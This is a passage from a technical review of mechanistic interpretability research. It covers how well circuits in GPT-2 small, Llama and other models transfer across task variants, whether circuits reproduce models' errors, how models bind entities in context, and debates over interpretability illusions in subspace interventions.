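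Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a description of the heads, but not of the algorithm. When two names are repeated, the new circuits don't explain how the model chooses which one to suppress. The order of the names matters a great deal. The model's logit difference is 2.83 if Mary comes first in the sentence and 1.20 if John does. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 is a decision point, because it responds about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first. But this head helps later heads detect repeats, so a stronger response to Mary should presumably make the model suppress that name more. The model actually does better when Mary comes first, so something else probably determines the choice.

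### From one wording to another

Rai, Geva and Yao tested transfer between prompts much more widely. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The name task has seven, including one in the passive voice, one with three people, and one with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. The other tasks are addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left out tasks that a model could not do.

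For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, an automatic method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below the one found on that second variant by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

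| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the overall figure of 43 in 136 mostly reflects that task, where the position of the requested object makes a large difference. But circuits for the name task transfer even less often, and in GPT-2 small none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. In one pair, the circuit found on prompts with John first scored 0.55 on prompts with Mary first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. On prompts with John first, the Mary-first circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the John-first circuit.

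Replacing names with letters broke transfer in both directions in all three models. The three-step rule treats names and letters alike, so it does not predict this. The models may reason in the same way in both cases but recognise names and letters with different components. Alternatively, the wording may matter, because "Person" comes right before each letter and also right before the answer, which gives the models another pattern to copy. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

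In this study, even a small drop in score can count as a failure to transfer. On Llama, the circuit for three people failed on the doubled-name prompts with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the native circuit. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the borrowed circuits kept between 42% and 94% of the native circuit's score.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an idea of how well circuits transfer when the mechanisms really are separate. Its researchers trained six models on prompts that differ only in their first token, which serves as a cue. One cue requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while the other requires it to ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised during training. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples with the same cue (0.999), but not between cues (−0.06). For language tasks whose prompts differed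 only in how common the words were, the score was between 0.81 and 0.99. Rai, Geva and Yao calculate their scores slightly differently, but by this standard even their seven double failures seem to involve partly shared mechanisms rather than unrelated ones.

In verb agreement, a circuit can transfer well between some sentence templates and badly between others. Yao and colleagues inserted activations of their small Pythia circuit from one template into another, and the verb's number usually changed about as reliably as when both sentences used the same template. Activations from the simplest template, however, did not work in the other templates, although activations from those templates worked in it. The circuit also worked on nouns and verbs not used to find it, including 36 new pairs of verb forms.

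Circuits found on a single prompt are much less dependable. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 small had to supply a verb after "The senators like to watch television shows and" and after "The teachers the parent". A circuit found on the first prompt favored the wrong verb form on the second, with a probability difference of −0.22 compared with 0.12 for the full model. The model may well handle the two prompts differently, since the first verb has to agree with a distant noun and the second with the nearest one. But a circuit from one prompt is also likely to contain a lot of noise.

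### One circuit for two mechanisms

The standard search will not reveal that a model uses several methods for one task. Rai, Geva and Yao showed this by mixing two tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing sequences scores −0.47 on the name task, which is worse than ablating every component, and the circuit for the name task scores only 0.24 on sequences. They then searched for a single circuit on a dataset split evenly between the two tasks. That circuit scored 0.63 on both, as high as or higher than the specialised circuits on their own tasks. The result was similar for addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.92 and 0.70, although each specialised circuit was nearly useless on the other task.

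The mixed circuits are mostly the two specialised circuits combined. Between 88% and 99% of their connections belonged to at least one of the two. A circuit can therefore have a good faithfulness score while containing two unrelated procedures, and a researcher who described it as one algorithm would be describing something the model never does. This does not happen with every mixture. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

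Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They calculate which connections matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer both ways, the method put nearly all the prompts into clusters dominated by one variant. In four pairs, each cluster's circuit clearly worked best on its own variant, but in the other three the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method finds the clearest differences. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

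Franco and colleagues found this kind of variety within the ordinary name task, where GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two groups according to the order of the names. They also compared translations of the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits again grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some of the signals between them differed. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though the comparison covered only six pairs of languages.

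Their results also complicate the finding that the doubled prompts reuse every head. Name mover 9.9 is in the circuit for both orders of the names, but it uses different signals to find the right name in each. A model can therefore use the same heads on two prompts while following different procedures.

### Reproducing the errors

An average score can hide disagreements between the circuit and the model on individual prompts, even when the wording stays the same. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the worst disagreements. In one docstring prompt, a function takes the arguments options, result, context, user, tag and error, and the docstring has already covered context and user. The model correctly continues with "tag", but the circuit gives "result".

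Here the model is right and the circuit is wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied prompts the model gets wrong, to check whether circuits make the same mistakes. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 ordinary name prompts, and it got 884 wrong. They measured how often a circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. The error agreement is the rate for the prompts it got wrong.

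The three-step rule, the rule about the subject and the rule about positions would each correctly predict GPT-2 small's answers on 99.1% of these prompts. But all three rules always give the right name, so they would predict none of the model's mistakes, and their error agreement would be zero.

| Task and circuit | Replacement for everything else | Agreement when the model is right | Error agreement |
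|---|---|---|---|
| Names, the 26 heads | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names, the 26 heads | Resampled | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Names, ACDC | Mean | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names, EAP-IG | Mean | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstrings, eight heads | Mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstrings, eight heads | Resampled | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstrings, EAP-IG | Mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit of 26 heads has a faithfulness of 0.96, but it gives the right name on five out of six of the model's errors. Errors are so rare that this mismatch hardly affects the average, and the circuit still matches the model's choice on about 98.8% of all prompts, slightly fewer than the three-step rule does.

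Error agreement can mislead on its own. With only two names to choose from, a coin flip would reproduce half the errors, far more than the circuit does, but it would also get half of the other prompts wrong. Error agreement is higher in the second row than in the first partly because resampling makes the circuit less accurate overall. In the docstring task, where the model chooses among 14 words, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly better than its right answers, so circuits don't always reproduce errors as poorly as they do on names.

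Zhang and colleagues considered whether the gap arose because the search prompts included too few of the model's errors. The automatic methods in the table tried to match the model's whole probability distribution, whether its answer was right or wrong. The gap remained on the names task, where the model got about 1% of the search prompts wrong. But it also appeared on multiple-choice science questions, where Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of that model's connections kept 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

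Low confidence explains some of the difference. Models tend to be less sure of their answers when they are wrong, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can more easily change the answer. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer given with about the same confidence. On one set of science questions, this matching lowered a Llama circuit's agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. For the 26 heads, matching made little difference under mean ablation, where agreement was still 94.9% on right answers and 14.8% on errors. Under resampling, matching reduced the gap from 50 percentage points to 31.

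### Attempts to repair the circuit

Several of Zhang and colleagues' repairs to name circuits reproduced more of the model's errors but fewer of its right answers. Giving errors half the total weight in the ACDC search raised agreement with the model on its errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on its right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on equal numbers of prompts that the model got right and wrong gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

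Another repair used replacement activations from prompts on which the model fails, and it also reproduced more of the model's errors. The researchers then tried a much cruder change, adding a fixed amount to the score of the repeated name on every prompt, which makes any circuit choose the wrong name more often. This reproduced at least as many errors as the repair and lost about as many right answers. An improvement in error agreement is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation unless it is larger than the improvement from such a shift.

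One repair clearly did. Zhang and colleagues started with the 26 heads and searched 3,574 head-position pairs for ones that would restore the model's errors. They added 63 pairs and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| With a fixed shift towards the repeated name | 98.9% | 20.4% |
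| With comparable random additions (median) | | 29.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 98.9% | 75.1% |

The selected additions recovered 137 errors and lost 106 right answers, so the circuit's overall agreement with the model barely changed. However, the circuit got better at identifying which prompts the model will fail on. Under resampling, the additions raised agreement on both errors (from 40.9% to 60.9%) and right answers. On another fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, the loss of right answers was 0.85 percentage points, about twice the earlier loss and above the limit the researchers had set.

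### Where the wrong names come from

The added heads made it possible to trace some of the errors. GPT-2 small wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". No version of the rule refers to the object, here the bone. Zhang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors.

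Much of this effect depends on the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers held the output of these heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. In another test, they inserted into the original circuit only the altered version of the part of the heads' output that comes from the second mention of the repeated name. This alone reproduced the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. So the object seems to change how well the heads suppress the repeated name, although nobody knows which property of a bone or a snack is responsible.

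A second source of error is how the model represents the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change this representation so that the name movers find the name less easily and the negative name movers, which lower its score, find it more easily. Inserting only this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, accidentally found an even stronger effect of the object. They ran 300 name prompts with eight different objects. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. They scored the first word the model produced, so an ordinary continuation such as "the" would also count as a failure. This makes the error rate much higher than in a choice between two names, and some of the 42 failures may not involve confusing Mary and John. Researchers had treated the objects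 as interchangeable, but the failure rate on this measure clearly depends on the object.

The researchers' attempt to explain the effect shows that a plausible explanation can fail when tested. One feature of the model's activations was about 56 times stronger on failed prompts than on successful ones, and an automatic description linked it to cryptographic keys, suggesting that the model had confused two meanings of "key". But when the researchers removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. In new random samples of prompts, the model still failed on at least 75% of those with keys, but this feature was the strongest sign of failure in only one of five samples.

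A readable algorithm for the name task could cover such errors with an added step in which the object weakens the suppression of the repeated name. To make predictions, that step would need a list of objects, and probably of names, with the strength of each one's effect, which would make it more like a table than a short rule.

### Predicting failure from the inside

Researchers can sometimes predict that a model will fail without knowing what it will answer instead. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. The researchers first identified variables that causally affect the model's answers. On a new prompt, they either checked whether the model had formed those variables properly or used the variables' values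 to predict whether the answer would be right. On prompts unlike the original ones, both methods outperformed predictors based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for the circuit that models use for sums written in digits. How strongly this circuit was active when the sums were written in words predicted which of three verbal formats were hardest, which models did best on them, and which individual problems a model solved. This measure did at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. Models almost always failed when they did not use the circuit, but using it did not guarantee the right answer.

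## Retrieving who goes with what: from one rule to a weighted mixture

Nobody has yet replaced the three-step rule for names with a short rule that also predicts GPT-2 small's mistakes, but researchers have improved on a simple rule for another behaviour. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should answer "Ann". The pairing of Ann with pie exists only in the prompt, so the model has to connect, or bind, the two words as it reads them. Researchers first explained this with a single rule about the order of the pairs. That rule failed in long lists, so researchers replaced it with a formula that predicts a probability for each candidate answer.

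### Tags for the first and second pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30B short texts that placed Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, a binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tag would be a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

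activation for word e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags as well restored it to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

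The tags do not record where a word stands in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two people or the two countries appeared to trade places, the answers hardly changed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts that later researchers took the tags to stand for order, so that the first pair gets one tag and the second pair another. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model can't reliably distinguish two tags that are close together. In that case, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. In one question-answering task, they found that the model used a different method of binding.

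In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama-7B that retrieve which object is in which box. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ended with "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that chose the right object 66% of the time, as often as the full model (chance was 14%). To learn what the heads pass to one another, they took activations from a prompt that asked about its third box and inserted them into a prompt that asked about its first. For about 70% of the heads in the two groups that pass information to the end of the prompt, the model then named the object in the third box of the second prompt, which suggests that these heads carry the box's position rather than the name of the object or the box.

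These results suggested a positional rule:

1. Find the group of words that contains the word in the question.
2. Note that group's place in the list.
3. Output the requested word from the group in that place.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a version of this rule through Llama-3-70B. The model reads a story in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and it has to report what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, ends up at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention retrieves the content.

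Belief tracking uses two lookbacks in a row. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second. At the drink's token, it stores the marks of the character and object that go with that drink. The question supplies a pointer to a character and an object, which the model uses to retrieve the drink's mark ("second"). It then uses that mark as a pointer to the drink itself ("coffee").

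One swap distinguishes the last two stages. The researchers took activations at the final token from a story in which Carla comes first and pours tea, and inserted them into the original story. Between layers 34 and 52, this made the model answer "beer". That is not the correct answer to either prompt, but it is what a pointer to the first drink should retrieve in the original story. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also concludes that models reread a binding from its source when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a persistent slot.

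If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model appears to use a third lookback to bring in what Carla knows. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves. All the experiments used 80 stories that the model got right. The experiments could not have revealed a weakness in the middle of a list, because the lists had only two items.

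### Three rules that give the same answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested the positional rule and two alternatives on lists of up to 20 groups. The lexical rule uses the word in the question to look up its partner, then outputs that partner. The reflexive rule follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

A transformer needs something like the reflexive rule because its attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't record at "Tim" that he goes with tea. To answer a question such as "Who loves tea?", it instead copies a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". The model then copies this pointer to the word "tea" in the question, and at the end of the prompt it follows the pointer back to "Tim".

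On an ordinary prompt, all three rules give the right answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts such as this one:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Paired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
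| Right answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the paired prompt, saved the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the original run. Each rule predicts a different result:

| Rule | What the swap carries over | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
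| None (the swap has no effect) | | tea |

The third row is ambiguous because "pie" is also the right answer to the paired prompt, so the swap may have carried over the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the paired prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the original, such as "cod". If the swap carried over a finished answer, the model should answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". It did when they repeated the swap one layer later, after retrieval. This is good evidence for a pointer, and the later swap also rules out that the model never outputs words missing from the prompt.

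The researchers found further evidence by blocking attention. The reflexive rule has to retrieve a pointer from the list. For questions that depend on this rule, they stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. The lexical rule needs only the question word itself. In a test of this rule, they stopped the question word from attending to any of the listed words, and accuracy was still 90%.

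### Twenty groups

The researchers ran the swaps on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included objects in boxes and musicians at a festival, and most had three items per group. The positional rule worked well when it pointed to the first or last few groups. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied most closely.

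Many of the remaining answers followed one of the other two rules, depending on which item in a group the question asked for. The model used the reflexive rule for the first item, as in "Who loves pie?", the lexical rule for the last item, and both for a middle item. Other answers matched none of the three rules but clustered around the group that the positional rule picked. The model seems to represent position only roughly, so it may pick the eighth or tenth group instead of the ninth. This fits well with Feng and Steinhardt's finding about nearby tags.

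Longer lists also make longer prompts, so prompt length could have caused the blurring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

### A formula for the mixture

To predict how the rules combine, the researchers wrote a formula that gives each group in the list a score. Let p, q and r be the groups picked by the positional, lexical and reflexive rules, and let n be the number of groups. The score of group i is

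score(i) = w_P × N(i; p, σ²) + w_L(q) × [i = q] + w_R(r) × [i = r]

σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on group p. Its width σ depends on p, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two rules each raise only one group's score. In the example above, p is 2, q is 1 and r is 3. Jam gets the curve's highest value, ale and pie get lower values from the curve plus a bonus each, and tea gets only a lower value from the curve. The scores convert to probabilities in the same way as logits.

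To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination of p, q and r in a 20-group list. They averaged the model's probabilities over the 150 runs, which gave 8,000 distributions. They fitted the formula to 70% of these, used 15% to decide when to stop, and tested it on the rest. Both the fitting and the test used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the formula's, and A is the average of the two, then

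similarity = 1 − ½ KL(P, A) − ½ KL(Q, A)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. A similarity of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have no outcomes in common. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, where a typical group is "John performed rock music on the piano".

| Explanation | Asked for the performer | Asked for the music | Asked for the instrument |
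|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mixture without the lexical rule | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mixture without the reflexive rule | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mixture without the positional rule | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mixture with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

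The mixture averages 0.95. The original positional rule averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely, partly because it puts all the probability on one group and this measure penalises confident mistakes. Blurring the position, to allow for the model tracking it imprecisely, raises the average to 0.76 on its own. That accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95.

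The size of the improvement also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the mixture scored 0.92 to 0.94, but the exact positional rule scored 0.53 to 0.56, about the same as equal probabilities. Blurred position alone scored 0.78 to 0.86. Qwen evidently relies more on position than Gemma does.

Few explanations in this field predict a distribution, but this one covers only the 20 candidate words. It also predicts averages across runs. If the model confidently answered "jam" in half of the 150 runs and "ale" in the other half, a formula that gave each word 50% would get a perfect score without predicting any single run. In the runs used to test it, a swap had usually made the rules disagree. On ordinary prompts, the three rules agree, and any one of them would usually predict the answer. The bell curve suggests that the model's rare mistakes on ordinary prompts should fall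 on neighbouring groups, but the similarity score does not test this.

### Filler text and different designs

Real documents rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. They tracked how often each rule determined Gemma 2 2B's answer on the box task. The pattern changed little at first, even when the prompt was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical rule lost influence, and the positional rule gained some but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. The change also means that weights fitted on short prompts would poorly predict the model's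 answers on long ones.

The mixture also depends on how a model represents word order. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position. Some newer designs vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some of them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models and divided the number of answers that followed the positional rule by the number that followed the other two rules. The ratio was at least 0.59 for all 13 models that use the same RoPE in every layer and at most 0.53 for all nine that vary it or omit it from some layers.

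These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained on the same amount of text with the same settings. The one with RoPE in every layer had a ratio of 0.30. Limiting half the layers to the most recent 128 tokens raised the ratio to 0.40. Removing RoPE from the remaining layers as well lowered it to 0.14.

Enouen and Galhotra expected a model that relies less on position to be good at finding relevant content but bad at choosing between similar items. When the task was to return several values stored under one key, a model without RoPE in its long-range layers scored 80.8% and a model with RoPE everywhere scored 35.0%. When the task was to pick one key out of four, and the keys shared two of their four words, the first model scored 57.4% and the second 84.6%. The mixture therefore helped predict a difference in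 behaviour that an overall score for long texts would not show. But the second model also did better when the keys had no words in common, by 97.0% to 88.2%, so similar wording is only part of the explanation.

These results don't show how the strongest current models bind words. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a separate "slot" where models store information about the previous entity but make only limited use of it. Newer frontier models could do a task that seems to require more than this, so they may have developed more sophisticated methods.

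### What the extra accuracy costs

The positional rule can be stated in one sentence and has no adjustable numbers. For a 20-group list, the mixture has 44: a lexical weight and a reflexive weight for each of the 20 places, one positional weight, and three numbers for the width of the bell curve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted these numbers separately for each model, task and type of question, with 1.2 million swaps each time. Equally precise predictions for a new model would probably require fitting the numbers again.

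Some of these numbers improve the score much more than others. Blurred position uses only four and scores between 0.69 and 0.84. For questions about the performer, adding the 20 reflexive weights raises the score from 0.69 to 0.94, and the 20 lexical weights then add only 0.01. For questions about the music, both sets of weights are roughly constant through the middle of the list, so a formula with far fewer numbers might do almost as well. The general account, blurred position plus two sharper rules that help in the middle, is still short enough to remember. It held across all nine models, while the exact weights apply only to the case they were fitted on.

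Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, offer a way to measure a related trade. They divide the possible inputs among several algorithms, so that each algorithm has to describe the network only on its own share. One option is a trivial algorithm that goes straight from input to output. It passes every swap but explains nothing. They define the strength of a hypothesis as

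strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm) / (all inputs)

and measure its accuracy by interchange intervention accuracy. Assigning everything to the trivial algorithm gives perfect accuracy and zero strength. Assigning everything to one detailed algorithm gives full strength, usually with more failed swaps.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the early layers, they could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In the layers between, no single algorithm fitted every input. Among algorithms that compute a partial sum, the one that adds the first two numbers before the third came closest. The gain from combining algorithms is clearest in their second task, which asks for the truth value of short logical formulas and has only 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, no single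 algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. Combining algorithms gained nothing when they accepted 80% accuracy, because each algorithm could then cover all the inputs alone.

A combination of algorithms has more chances to fit by luck, because the search assigns inputs to an algorithm after seeing which swaps worked. As with the cliques in the study of quantifiers, you can't tell from the resulting division alone which algorithm a new input belongs to. The formula for binding builds on the same approach but avoids this problem. All three rules contribute to every answer, and their weights depend on positions in the list, which anyone can read from the prompt.

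Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, instead train a classifier to predict whether an algorithm will hold for a new input. As in the quantifier study, they join inputs that pass the swap in both directions, but accept a set in which only 98% of pairs are joined. Comparing this set with the remaining inputs can reveal what the algorithm lacks. In one test, GPT-2 small had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", and swapping what looked like the final answer worked 78% of the time. It worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. The activations evidently held C, and the hypothesis needed another variable for "A and B". Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula.

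Li and colleagues then applied the method to the positional rule, using lists of ten groups and Gemma 2 2B. Only 24% of the pairs were joined. The large set consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, so a simple amendment is to trust the positional rule only for those four places. Among new prompts selected this way, 90% of the swaps worked. A classifier that used features of the model's activations instead of the place in the list raised this to 98%, but its selection rule is much harder to state. Both classifiers were trained only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so they predict failures of the positional rule rather than wrong answers by the model.

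## Algorithms that pass the test although the model does not run them

In their study of binding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a whole activation from one run into another, so the inserted numbers were ones the model produces itself. Many other studies swap only one direction within an activation, and a search such as DAS picks that direction because swaps along it give the predicted answers. The resulting activation mixes two runs, and the model may never produce anything like it on ordinary text. Such a swap can succeed even if the model does not use the variable the researcher is looking for.

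### A dormant route to the right answer

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda explained how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their argument needs two directions at right angles. One is disconnected: activations along it differ between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network responds to the difference. The other is dormant: a change along it would change the output, but both prompts have about the same value there. Neither is any use for a swap by itself, since the first has no effect and the second has nothing to carry over. But a search can combine them:

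v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

If D is the difference between source and base along the disconnected direction, a swap along v replaces the base's activation h_b with

h_b + ½D × (v_disconnected + v_dormant)

The network ignores the change along the disconnected direction, while the change along the dormant one pushes the output towards the source's answer.

Their toy example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit). Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source:

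| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the third unit swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, swapped along an equal mix of the first two units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only the third unit carries the number to the output in an ordinary run. The swap in the last row leaves that unit at 1, yet the network still outputs 5. Anyone who looked only at outputs would rate the two swaps equally.

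In a transformer, this is most likely to happen in the hidden activations of MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so most directions among its neurons are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a variable should contain a false direction for it. In the name task, they found a false direction that seemed to hold the position signal, in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for this signal that they consider genuine, and supported it with further experiments on the mechanism. They expect searches in the residual stream to be less prone to the problem.

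The same effect may explain why edits to a model's facts work even in layers that do not seem to store those facts. Such an edit makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, and can, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit of this kind, so the edit may also work through a dormant route.

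### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that the geometry is common but think the check for illusions is unsound. That check splits a direction into a part that affects the next step of the network and a part that doesn't, then repeats the swap with only the first part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as an illusion.

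Wu and colleagues applied the check to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides regard as the right answer. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. That is 20% of the full effect, so the check rejects the correct direction. By the same calculation, the false direction keeps 40%. The original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected this to make the result worse, but it brings the output to 5 for both directions, so the check accepts both. With or without rescaling, the check fails to single out the false direction in this network.

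The difficulty has a general cause. Earlier layers determine which activations occur, and later layers determine which directions affect the output. These directions need not match those along which activations vary, so a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that don't affect the output.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from the name task. Makelov and colleagues measured how far their swaps lowered the logit difference. In the MLP layers, the swaps produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while the Alpaca study reported about 85% even on unfamiliar prompts. Wu and colleagues read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. That seems fair, but it weakens only this example, since the false swap in the toy network works every time.

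The remaining disagreement is partly about what belongs to a mechanism. The false direction can be described as one of a pair that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. The swap changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues accept this kind of description and compare the toy network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer contains pairs that cancel perfectly. The choice between these views does not affect predictions of a model's ordinary answers, because a pair that always cancels has no effect on them.

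### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

DAS allows only rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, under these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
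2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
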